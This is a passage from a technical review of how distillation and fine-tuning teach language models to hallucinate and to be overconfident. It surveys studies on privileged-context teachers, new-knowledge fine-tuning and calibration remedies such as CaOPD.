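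A closed-book student, then, can learn overconfidence from sourced statements as well as invented ones. The true year and the made-up designer both train it to state that kind of detail without a passage. Deleting Orrin from the dataset would remove one false belief, but the student would still learn to answer this way from the statements that remain.

The argument fails if the teacher has no information that the student lacks. An open-book student with the teacher's passage has the same grounds for confidence in the year as the teacher had, although a weaker student may be unable to draw the same inference or do the same arithmetic. A closed-book student that has memorised the year no longer needs to guess it. The argument also fails if the teacher hedges whenever the student would be unsure, though this requires some knowledge of the student. Later work has formalised the argument as propositions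 about privileged context. Reinforcement learning could correct the student's overconfidence, since a reward that penalises confident errors favours calibration, but a badly designed reward can introduce other faults.

### Taking one's own answer as evidence

Once the student has written a guess, it predicts its next words partly from that guess. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse this with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, without information about what the boxes hold, learns that the expert opens each box half of the time and always finds the prize. Both are correct predictions about the expert. But when the model itself picks a box at random, it predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although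 the true chance is 50%.

The mistake lies in treating the choice as a sign of what the chooser knew. Ortega and colleagues correct it by treating the model's own choice as an intervention, written do(a), which carries no information about the boxes:

P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2

A second example, with five slot machines, shows that the error can persist even after contrary evidence. One machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that picks machine 3 at random, and treats this as an expert's choice, raises its belief that machine 3 is the best from 20% to 60%. If the machine then fails to pay out, the belief falls to 33%, still above the original 20%, when it should be about 8%. Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of twenty rounds for each method.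 The model that treated its own choices as evidence settled mostly on a wrong machine in two runs, while the corrected model ended mostly on the best machine in all three.

The same can happen to a student trained on bridge records. In training, "The bridge opened in 1931" came from a teacher that had read the passage, so later sentences could safely build on the date. When the student generates text, it may pick "1931" from ten equally likely years and then continue as if the date came from the passage. It might add that the bridge was finished during the Depression, or state high confidence when someone asks whether the date is right. Ortega and colleagues also warn that putting a model's text back into a training corpus will only confirm the model's errors.

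The effect disappears if no hidden variable influenced the teacher's words, and it is small if the student's input already reveals that variable. An open-book student has the passage, so its own sentence adds nothing to what it can read about the date. More recordings of the same kind do not help a closed-book student, because every recorded choice depended on information that the recordings omit. Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to let the model make its own choices during training while the expert shows what it would have done. On-policy distillation is similar and could teach a student that its own "1931" is weak evidence, but the teacher would still have the passage when it replies.

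### Errors from error-free data

Even if a developer removes every false statement from the training data, a calibrated model can still make errors, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A revised version appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

The proof links writing to a simpler task, judging whether a text is valid. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a valid set V and an error set E. The test for the simpler task consists half of valid texts from the training distribution and half of errors drawn uniformly from E. Any language model can take this test: it accepts a text if its probability for that text exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Each error that it wrongly accepts makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes that error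 with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least twice as much. With a similar argument for valid texts that it wrongly rejects, this gives

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V| / |E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold. Cross-entropy training tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce the loss.

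Telling valid text from errors is easy when a pattern separates them, as in spelling. It is hard for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

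The share of facts that appear only once in the data can be used to estimate how often the next question will be one the data never covered, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many species in a bird survey have been seen only once, many others probably remain unseen. In a dataset with one record per passage, almost every question about an obscure bridge appears once, so most questions about other obscure bridges will be new to the student. The facts that appear once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong, because it may have memorised all of them.

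The full bound has correction terms that matter for small datasets. With N training examples and at least |E| wrong answers per question, it holds with a probability of at least 99% and reads

error rate ≥ (share seen once) − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

For birthdays, |E| is 364. If the model is calibrated and 20% of the examples are facts seen once, the bound is about 18% for 100 million examples. For 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, so the bound guarantees nothing. Even if every fact appeared once, the bound at that size would be only about 9%. The theorem therefore describes pretraining better than a small distillation run, although the reason behind it, that a model must guess about facts it has never seen, applies to both.

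Even if the training text answers some questions with "I don't know", Kalai and colleagues' bound on errors still holds for the rest. The bound does not apply to a model that gives up calibration in their sense. For example, a system that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Further training can move a student toward this behavior, but most benchmarks discourage it because they score a refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

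Kalai and colleagues assume clean data and expect higher error rates when the data contains errors. Their model also leaves out hidden context, so it cannot represent whether a passage supported a statement. They mention another common definition of hallucination, a statement without grounding in the training data, and note that their bound covers it when all the data is valid. This definition fails for a blurred dataset, where "Thomas Orrin designed it" is grounded in the student's training data even though nothing supported it when the teacher wrote it.

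### Learning from a teacher that sometimes makes mistakes

Some errors in the data might cancel out if the student saw enough examples. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study when this is possible, using a formula much like the mixture above:

noisy teacher = (1 − η) · clean teacher + η · noise

Here η is the chance that a step, such as a token, comes from the noise. The aim is to match the clean teacher using only the noisy one.

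Offline, the student learns from a fixed set of the teacher's texts. Even if it knows both η and the noise distribution, the number of texts it needs can grow in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), where H is the number of steps. With η = 0.1, this factor is about 10 for 20 steps and about 46,000 for 100 steps. It grows this fast because long texts are rarely free of noise. The chance of 100 steps without noise is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. Online, as in on-policy distillation, the noisy teacher responds to the student's own text, so the teacher's earlier mistakes do not accumulate, and the number of examples the student needs grows only polynomially with length.

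Their experiments support the difference but also show that ordinary on-policy distillation may not be enough. A small transformer had to add 31 numbers modulo 7 step by step, learning from a teacher that made an error with probability 0.2 at each token and never recovered. The student learned nothing from training on the teacher's texts, nor from standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million interactions. Variants in which the student always wrote its most probable token reached perfect accuracy. On school mathematics problems, with a teacher so noisy that it got none right, only one of these variants learned anything.

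This model fits slips in arithmetic better than invented facts about bridges. It assumes the same noise rate η at every step, so the clean answer can still stand out after many samples. But when a passage doesn't name a bridge's designer, the teacher may invent one every time. All of the answers at that point in the record are then noise, and asking the teacher again only confirms them. The student never sees "not stated", which the clean teacher would have written.

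The student usually does not know the noise distribution either. Sriraman and colleagues show that the clean teacher may then be impossible to identify, even if it always gives the same answer to the same question. Their guarantee for this case requires limits on how frequent the noise is and how much of it falls on any one answer. A teacher that always fills an empty designer field breaks the limit on frequency. On-policy distillation should therefore help with occasional mistakes in long answers, but much less with a systematic habit of filling gaps.

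### Predictions that experiments can test

An open-book student sees the passage, which shows which statements are sourced. After training on blurred records, the student should still add a designer to passages that name none, about as often as its teacher did, and label the addition "extracted". Changing the date in the passage should change the year in the student's answer, but the invented designer should mostly stay the same. This would show that the student treats sourced and invented statements differently even though it gives them the same label. Training on the same records without the inventions should largely stop the additions, because the passage would then contain everything the student needs to produce the records. If the additions continued at the same rate, pretraining would be a more likely cause than the distilled data.

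When sourced and invented statements match in style, topic and familiarity, a closed-book student should claim a source equally often for both. Its provenance ECE should then be close to the share of invented statements in the data. A probe of its activations should separate the two kinds better if they occur in separate records than if every record mixes them. The student should also state more confidence in a date after writing it than when rating the same date beforehand, and this difference should shrink if the student receives the passage.

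Removing the invented statements should help a closed-book student less than an open-book one. The closed-book student should repeat fewer false claims about who designed a bridge, but it should still give unhedged answers about bridges absent from its training data, because it learned from a teacher that could read the answers, which the student cannot do. The sharpest test of the argument about better-informed teachers uses a dataset in which every answer is true and sourced but unfamiliar to the student. If the argument is right, training on this dataset should increase the student's confident errors on other questions.

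## Experiments with true answers the student could not have known

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, came close to running this test. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short questions with true answers from Wikidata, a public database, and varied how many of the answers were new to the model. No teacher model wrote the answers, but the setting otherwise matches a closed-book student that learns only from sourced statements.

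### Known and unknown answers

Gekhman and colleagues tested what the model already knew by having it answer each question 170 times. They used ten prompts with different example questions, and for each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. A fact was "highly known" if the most probable answer was right under all ten prompts, and "unknown" if none of the 170 answers was right. The facts in between were "maybe known" or "weakly known". About 36% of the facts were unknown.

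Each training set had 6,142 examples. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with them, so the model had to rely on what it knew before. It learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. After five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the unknown examples had done almost no harm, probably because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and test accuracy had fallen. A simple formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

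accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned / all examples)

For a model that has learned its whole training set, this gives 44.2% if the model already knew every example and 28.6% if it knew none. The measured figure for a training set of only unknown facts was lower, at 25.8%.

That model also got only 55.8% of the highly known test questions right. Long training alone does not explain this, because a model that made 50 passes through maybe-known facts got 97.5% of those questions right. Accuracy also fell on seven types of question that were absent from training, by up to 6 percentage points, compared with up to 14 on the types included in training.

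True, sourced data can make a student give more wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy rather than confidence, but the student had learned to answer every question without hedging, so it did not hedge its extra errors either. In another test, they took a training set in which the student did not know half the answers and replaced those answers with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the student answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, right answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3% and wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4%.

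### What a student answers when it does not know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at what a student writes when a question is beyond its knowledge. Their explanation is that a model can reduce its loss on unfamiliar examples without learning each answer. It only has to find the one distribution P that works best for all of them together:

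P_default = argmin_P Σ L(P, answer)

The sum covers the unfamiliar training examples, and L is the training loss. With cross-entropy, P_default is the mix of answers among those examples, as in the mixture formula. The student would then use the same mix for other bridges it doesn't know.

One experiment used Llama 2 7B and multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, in equal numbers, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached 50% B and 50% C. When the unfamiliar answers were also spread evenly in training, its predictions approached an even spread. With the first training set, predicting B and C equally, rather than all four letters equally, cuts the average loss on unfamiliar examples from ln 4 (1.39) to ln 2 (0.69)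 without any knowledge of the subject.

A second experiment used trivia questions. A model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, gave that response more often as the test questions became less familiar. A third model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions. It gave that response equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the label was useful only when it matched a difference the model could detect.

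Reinforcement learning can also change the default. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a guess with probability p of being right earns 5p − 3 on average. If "I don't know" also earns −3, guessing is never worse. If it earns zero, guessing has a higher expected reward only when p is above 0.6. The models guessed when trained with the −3 reward for "I don't know" and abstained when trained with the zero reward.

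The same problem affects models that judge text. One judge was trained on biographies written by GPT-3.5, which contain facts the judge had no way to check, and it scored unfamiliar biographies much too high. Another judge was trained on text written by its own base model and avoided this error. A student trained with the second judge wrote biographies in which 64% of the facts were true, compared with 53% for a student trained with the first.

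### Biographies from a teacher with documents

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot that is closer to distillation. Llama-2 7B served as both teacher and student, but only the teacher received retrieved documents. The teacher wrote biographies of 500 people for training, and the students then wrote biographies of 183 other people from memory. FActScore measures the percentage of individual claims in a biography that Wikipedia supports.

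| Model | FActScore | Supported claims per biography | Unsupported claims per biography |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model without documents | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Teacher: base model with documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Student trained on the base model's own text | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Student trained on the teacher's text | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference training on the model's own text | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
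| Preference training towards the teacher's text | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The teacher's text was much more accurate than the base model's own text, but the student trained on it was slightly less accurate. The 2.2-point gap is small for 183 biographies and could be partly chance. Preference training, which raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one, had a much larger effect. When the teacher's text was preferred and the base model's own text rejected, the student's score fell to 23.5. The student wrote about as many supported claims as before and 11 more unsupported ones. Copying the teacher's length would not explain the increase, since the teacher made slightly fewer claims than the base model. Lin and colleagues suspect that the teacher's text contained information the student did not know. But preference training also pushed the student away from its own text,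 which may have caused some of the drop.

Wikipedia supported only 55.4% of the claims in the teacher's biographies, and the unsupported claims were not marked. Lin and colleagues did not train a student on the supported claims alone, so the pilot does not measure how much harm the unsupported ones did.

Training on a model's own text doesn't always help, either. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods with Llama-3-8B on the same 183 test subjects. Training on the model's own text gave 30.3% accurate claims, compared with 32.7% for Wikipedia text and 41.2% for only the Wikipedia entries already familiar to the model. This supports the role of familiarity, but not a general rule that a model should be trained on its own text.

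*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* varies the source of the training text separately from the choice of claims within it. The text came from either Wikipedia or the model itself. One filter kept claims that the Wikipedia text supported. Another used a probe of the model's internal activations to keep claims the model seemed to treat as true. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B on biographies.

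| Training text | Filter | Supported claims | Claims per biography | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | None needed | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia | Probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model's own | Random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own | Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own | Probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Shorter biographies tend to be more accurate, and the probe removed more claims than the Wikipedia filter did, so the researchers cut each training text to the same number of claims under every method. Even with randomly chosen claims, the share of supported claims rose from 29.6% to 53.4%, as the biographies became much shorter and refusals more common. Choosing claims with the probe added another 23 points. Refusal rates were similar across the trained models, so they explain little of the difference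 between filters. The best student wrote fewer supported claims per biography than the original model, about 8 compared with roughly 19, while unsupported claims fell from roughly 44 to about 2.5.

The training text selected by the probe contained more errors than the text that passed the Wikipedia filter, but it produced the better student. This is less surprising for two reasons. The researchers had trained the probe on claims about other people that they had checked against Wikipedia, so it did not purely measure the model's own beliefs. The claims that only the probe accepted also tended to be less specific, which makes them easier to get right. Wikipedia text sometimes worked better than the model's own text. For medical definitions, Mistral reached 56.8% with Wikipedia text and 41.1% with randomly chosen claims of its own.

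Filtering the model's own text against Wikipedia raised the share of supported claims by 16 points over random selection, so removing unsupported statements can help a closed-book student. But the claims Wikipedia confirms in that text are mostly facts the model already knew, so the filter selects for familiarity as well as support. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) notes that controlled studies have since found the same harm from unknown facts at the level of single claims in instruction data.

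### Damaged memories or a habit of guessing

When a student starts to fail on questions it used to answer correctly, it may have learned to answer whether or not it knows, or the new facts may have damaged the old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue mainly for the second explanation. They first reproduced the original result with Qwen 2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on highly known questions outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Without those facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

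They then taught the model which countries a set of invented places belonged to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from parts of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names were realistic and by at most 4 points when they were random identifiers. With 10,000 facts, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more realistic.

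They explain this by treating the model's memory as a store in which similar names share space. When the model learns a new fact, its score for answer y to a question about an old place changes by

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate and the k terms are the model's internal representations of the two place names. The u terms are vectors for answers, where a is the new answer and ū is the average under the model's current prediction. If the two representations overlap little, the last factor is near zero and the model keeps the old fact. If they overlap more, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece.

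Kaplan and colleagues argue that a general habit of guessing would have done equal harm with identifiers and with real place names. This counts against a habit that applies to every question, but the model could easily tell the identifiers from real places, so it might have learned to guess only about the identifiers. Their test also used questions that the model had once answered correctly, while the clearest results of Kang and colleagues concern questions the model could never answer. Both accounts may be right. Interference would explain why a student forgets, and the default answer would explain what it writes about bridges it never knew.

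Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, measured confidence more directly. They trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of invented people. For a person it has never seen, a calibrated model should assign probabilities that match the overall frequencies of birthplaces, employers and so on. The models instead became overconfident about unseen people as soon as they began to learn facts about individuals, although every training statement was true within the artificial world. The mixture formula does not predict this failure of truth calibration. The models were still less confident about unseen people than about those in the training data, so their token probabilities partly indicated whether a person was familiar.

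When Zucchet and colleagues then added new people, the models lost much of their ability to recall facts about the old ones within a few hundred steps. Mixing in biographies of the old people helped only partly.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied how the distribution of unknown facts across a dataset affects a model. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the birth year, death year, university and subject of study of invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about them. When every answer of one type was new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. This happened after only three passes through the data, so a short training run is not always safe. Even a few new facts did severe damage if the type contained no known facts. In the bridge records, unknown designers might do more harm if the student recognises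 none of the names in that field than if the same number were scattered among familiar ones.

Shared wording also helped the harm spread. Training on unknown facts in one reasoning task cut accuracy by 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7 points on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. Teacher models often generate thousands of records from one template, which could spread the harm further.

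Dang and colleagues found that their model paid less attention to people's names after it learned new facts, and that limiting this change reduced the errors. Zucchet and colleagues, however, found stable attention patterns and reproduced the main effects in a small network without attention. The results of Kaplan and colleagues favour Zucchet's account. When they froze the attention layers and trained only the feed-forward layers, which store many facts, the model forgot as much as in ordinary training. The damage therefore does not require changes to the attention weights, although attention can still shift when other layers change.

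The proposed fixes suit different aims. Training only the attention layers suits a student that needs just a format or a skill, because it learns almost none of the new facts and keeps most of the old ones. For a student that also needs the facts, Kaplan and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the model from early in training and penalise the student for moving away from the copy's token probabilities. This cut the drop on known questions from about 15 points to 2, while the student learned nearly as many new facts. The student would presumably learn "Orrin" as well as "1931". Dang and colleagues instead put known examples at the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of training on known facts alone. Mixing the same examples in at random worked less well.

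### Learning the facts before the task

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by making sure that the student already knows each answer when it learns to give it. Their method uses LoRAs, small sets of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model or remove. They first train a knowledge LoRA on the facts in the dataset, then freeze it and train a skill LoRA on the task itself:

minimise L(θ₀ + Δknowledge + Δskill; task data) over Δskill only

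where θ₀ is the original model. Afterwards they remove the knowledge LoRA, so the student has to apply the skill to its original knowledge.

For biographies, all the training data described fictitious people. GPT-4 wrote several versions of each life with different facts, and a separate knowledge LoRA learned each version. The skill LoRA had to give the facts from whichever knowledge LoRA was attached. After this training, 45.3% of the resulting student's claims about real people were accurate, compared with 32.7% after ordinary training on Wikipedia text. Ordinary training on the same fictitious biographies, without the knowledge stage, gave 15.4%.

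The last comparison is the most useful here because the biographies were fictitious both times, and the main difference was whether the model had access to the facts when it was trained to write them down. In another test, two new knowledge LoRAs contained conflicting facts about the same invented people. The student's answers matched whichever LoRA was attached about 95% of the time, so it had learned to use the facts available to it rather than produce something plausible.

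The method can also teach hedging. Liu and colleagues varied how many paraphrases of each fact the knowledge LoRA saw, and used "I think it might be" as the target for facts with few paraphrases. The student then hedged or abstained more often about obscure real subjects. For questions the model could not answer, the rate of "I don't know" responses was only slightly higher than with an existing method (85.6% versus 85.3%).

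A developer could apply this to the bridge records by first teaching a removable knowledge LoRA both the opening year, "1931", and the designer, "Orrin". Training would then do less to teach the skill LoRA to guess. The skill LoRA would still learn to write "extracted" after both statements, because the knowledge LoRA contains both answers in the same way.

### From familiarity to sourcing

These experiments vary whether the student knew an answer, but not whether the answer had a source. They compare a copied date for a bridge the student knows with a copied date for one it doesn't. None of them compares sourced and invented answers that are equally unfamiliar, or has the student report whether its statements have a source. They therefore support the conclusion that removing every invented statement would not stop a closed-book student from learning to guess. This conclusion is about truth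 calibration, and the experiments don't directly test provenance calibration.

These studies also didn't test false statements about familiar subjects. Gekhman and colleagues chose not to use made-up facts, partly because a false answer about a familiar subject would overwrite knowledge rather than add to it. Liu and colleagues used only invented people. A teacher that gives a famous bridge the wrong designer could do a kind of damage that neither study measured.

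Invented statements may sometimes be easier for a student than sourced ones. A teacher that fills a gap from memory often uses common facts or familiar names, which a student from the same model family may also know. The source passage may contain an obscure date that neither model has seen, and that date would then do more to teach guessing than a designer's name that the teacher supplied from memory. The opposite could happen with a much larger teacher that adds obscure facts. A developer would have to test the student to find out which case applies.

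Filtering by source and filtering by familiarity therefore solve different problems. A source filter keeps "1931" and removes "Orrin", while a familiarity filter would remove "1931" and might keep "Orrin". *PRISM* (2026) warns that training on fixed target texts can lead a model to confidently repeat what it does not reliably know. Training on the teacher's token probabilities would not necessarily prevent this, because a teacher given the passage assigns "1931" a probability close to 1.

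Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment suggests what would happen if the developer labelled each statement as sourced or invented. Their student used "I don't know" selectively when that answer had been assigned by familiarity in training, but indiscriminately when it had been assigned at random. If sourced and invented statements are equally unfamiliar and look alike, a source label would be effectively random for a closed-book student. The student would probably learn how often each label appears, but not which one fits a new statement.

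## Experiments with teachers that see information the student lacks

On-policy self-distillation uses one model as both student and teacher, so the teacher has extra information but no extra ability. The student sees only a question, while the teacher also sees a solution, an example answer or feedback. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews these methods in mathematics and describes the training cycle.

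The student first writes an answer. As in other on-policy distillation, the teacher then supplies token probabilities for that answer, but here it has the privileged context in view. Training reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two roles, added up over the answer:

L = Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y before t) ‖ π(· | x, z, y before t))

where x is the question, z is the privileged context and y is the student's answer. The student's weights change slightly, it writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. Some methods freeze the teacher at the original weights, while others let it follow the student slowly. Some also swap the two distributions in the loss.

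### When the teacher's confidence becomes a target

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had the model end each answer with a line such as "Confidence: 0.85". The loss also covers these tokens, so the student learns to match the teacher's confidence, which may come from context the student lacks. Zhang and colleagues explain the problem with three propositions that use two success rates. The student's rate, μ(x), is how often it answers question x correctly on its own. The teacher's rate, μ_T(x, z), is how often it answers the question correctly with context z.

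They call the first proposition the information gap. If the teacher's success rate depends on the context, the student cannot work it out from the question alone. Its best guess, in terms of squared error, is the average over contexts:

g(x) = E[μ_T(x, z) | x]

Zhang and colleagues then equate this average with μ(x). That step holds only if the student's answers match the teacher's answers averaged over contexts, as in the mixture formula. Suppose a student gets 30% of its answers right. If half of the contexts raise the teacher's rate to 50% and the other half are misleading and lower it to 10%, the teacher's average is also 30%.

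The proposition on optimism bias rules this case out because it assumes that developers choose helpful contexts, such as correct solutions, so the teacher's average success rate is higher than the student's. It follows almost directly that the teacher's rate is too optimistic a target for the student. But under this assumption, the best guess at the teacher's rate cannot equal μ(x). For example, if correct solutions raise the teacher's rate to 90% or 98%, equally often, the best guess is 94%, which is 64 percentage points above the student's rate.

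If every context makes the teacher right every time, the student can match the teacher's confidence exactly by always stating 100%, even though it still gets only 30% right. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' description of that confidence as a target the student can never quite reach, and it makes the practical problem worse.

The remaining proposition, entropy collapse, concerns how varied the answers are. With A for the answer, the chain rule for entropy gives

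H(A | x) = H(A | x, z) + I(A; z | x)

where the last term is the information that the context carries about the answer. If this term is positive, the answers vary less once the context is known. Zhang and colleagues argue that the loss then forces the student's answers to become equally narrow, but the formula doesn't establish this.

Suppose a closed-book student cannot tell certain bridges apart, and that 70% of the passages about them give 1931 as the opening year and 30% give 1932. The loss is smallest when the student's probability for year v is proportional to

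exp(Σ_z P(z | x) · log q_z(v))

where q_z(v) is the teacher's probability for that year after reading passage z. If the teacher gives 99% to the year in its passage, the student gives about 86% to 1931, rather than 70%. If the teacher gives 99.9%, the student gives 94%. With ten equally common years, however, the student still gives each one 10%. The loss exaggerates an existing majority but doesn't create one.

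None of the propositions implies that training widens the gap between the student's confidence and its accuracy, because training can raise accuracy too.

### Confidence before and after training

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on tool-use tasks, in which the model must choose the right function call. They used two existing methods. In Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), the teacher saw a reference answer. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), it saw one of the model's own attempts that an automatic checker had accepted.

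On the chemistry questions, SDFT raised Qwen3-8B's mean confidence from 0.897 to 0.972 and its accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1%. The overconfidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) therefore narrowed from 58.7 to 48.1 points. The gap narrowed in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' combinations of model, task and method, although they write that distillation widened it. Mean confidence rose in all eight, but accuracy rose more.

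The students were still badly overconfident. After SDFT, Qwen3-8B's mean stated confidence on tool use was 0.996, but its accuracy was 67.6%. Its confidence also became almost useless for ranking answers. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had strictly higher confidence 39.6% of the time before training and 8.5% afterwards, because so many answers tied near 1.0. The same measure improved in two of the four SDFT comparisons.

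These results don't show that the teacher's extra information caused the overconfidence. The base models were already very overconfident. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards right answers and has no better-informed teacher, produced a higher calibration error (ECE) than SDPO in three of four comparisons. On chemistry with Qwen3-8B, for example, the ECE was 0.169 with GRPO and 0.157 with SDPO. Robert and Qader recommend a control in which the teacher receives an empty or random context, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

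In the SDFT example prompt that Zhang and colleagues print, the reference answer shown to the teacher already ends with "Confidence: 1.0". The teacher could copy this number without estimating its own chance of being right. The experiment therefore shows that the student inherits high stated confidence, but not how much of that confidence came from the teacher knowing the answer.

Zhang and colleagues also see a general "Scaling Law of Miscalibration", in which greater capability does not eliminate overconfidence. After SDFT, Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters had a mean confidence near 1.0. But results varied among the 12 larger models they tested on the chemistry questions without further training. Claude Opus 4.6 got 83.8% right with a mean confidence of 0.838, GPT-5.2 got 63.3% right with 0.608, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 71.9% right with 0.997. The developers have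 not disclosed enough about training to explain these differences.

### Using the student's own success rate

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CaOPD, keeps the teacher's guidance on the answer but replaces the confidence target. The student answers each question several times without the privileged context, and a checker marks the answers. With K attempts, the new target is

μ̂(x) = (number of right answers) / K

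If a student gets three of eight attempts right, the target is 0.375. The method writes this number into both the student's answer and the teacher's context, then applies the usual loss. It updates the number as the student improves. The table shows the overconfidence gap in percentage points, where a negative figure means the student was underconfident.

| Model and task | Before training | SDFT | SDFT with new target | SDPO | SDPO with new target |
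| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 58.7 | 48.1 | −11.8 | 12.9 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 32.4 | 32.0 | −0.7 | 31.1 | −5.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 49.3 | 43.0 | 8.1 | 31.9 | 22.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 36.7 | 30.5 | 17.0 | 30.5 | 11.0 |

Accuracy stayed about the same or rose. Two reinforcement learning methods that penalise miscalibration also lowered calibration error, but Qwen3-8B trained with them reached 65.8% and 61.6% accuracy on chemistry, compared with 80.3% for SDPO with the new target.

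With SDFT and the new target, Qwen3-8B's average gap on tool use was only −0.7 points, but its ECE was still 0.228, down from 0.321. The gap was small because the student was too confident on some answers and not confident enough on others, and these errors mostly cancelled out in the average.

How much computation the remedy adds depends on the method. SDPO already samples several answers per question, so the remedy adds only the checking. SDFT normally samples one, so the remedy adds K more. Zhang and colleagues used eight, and the students remained overconfident with four or fewer. A single attempt can only produce a target of 0 or 1, which cannot teach intermediate confidence. The remedy also needs a way to grade answers. When Zhang and colleagues used agreement with the teacher's answer instead of a checker, calibration on chemistry was almost as good, with an ECE of 0.271 rather than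 0.266.

Better calibration on one task does not always carry over to another. After training on tool use, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.358 on chemistry, compared with 0.599 after ordinary SDFT. After training on chemistry, its ECE on tool use was 0.307, hardly better than the untrained model's 0.324. It stated a mean confidence of 0.954 on tool use but got only 64.7% right.

### How richer context removes expressions of doubt

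Many reasoning models also express uncertainty in the long passages they write before answering, using words such as "wait" or "maybe". In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how often ten such words appeared as they varied the information they gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They used 100 mathematics problems that the model usually got wrong.

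| What the model saw | Right answers | Tokens per response | Doubt words per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning section | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter responses explain only part of the fall in doubt words. The count per thousand tokens also drops, from about 14 with only the problem to under 5 with the full solution.

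Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct responses of one kind or the other. With responses written from the problem alone, its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, changed little, from 54.8% to 51.0%. With responses written from the full solution, it fell to 20.2%, and its score on the easier MATH500 problems fell from 92.2% to 65.5%. Every training response was correct, so false statements cannot explain the drop. The student had learned to write short, direct solutions like a model that already had the answer, and was then worse at finding answers itself.

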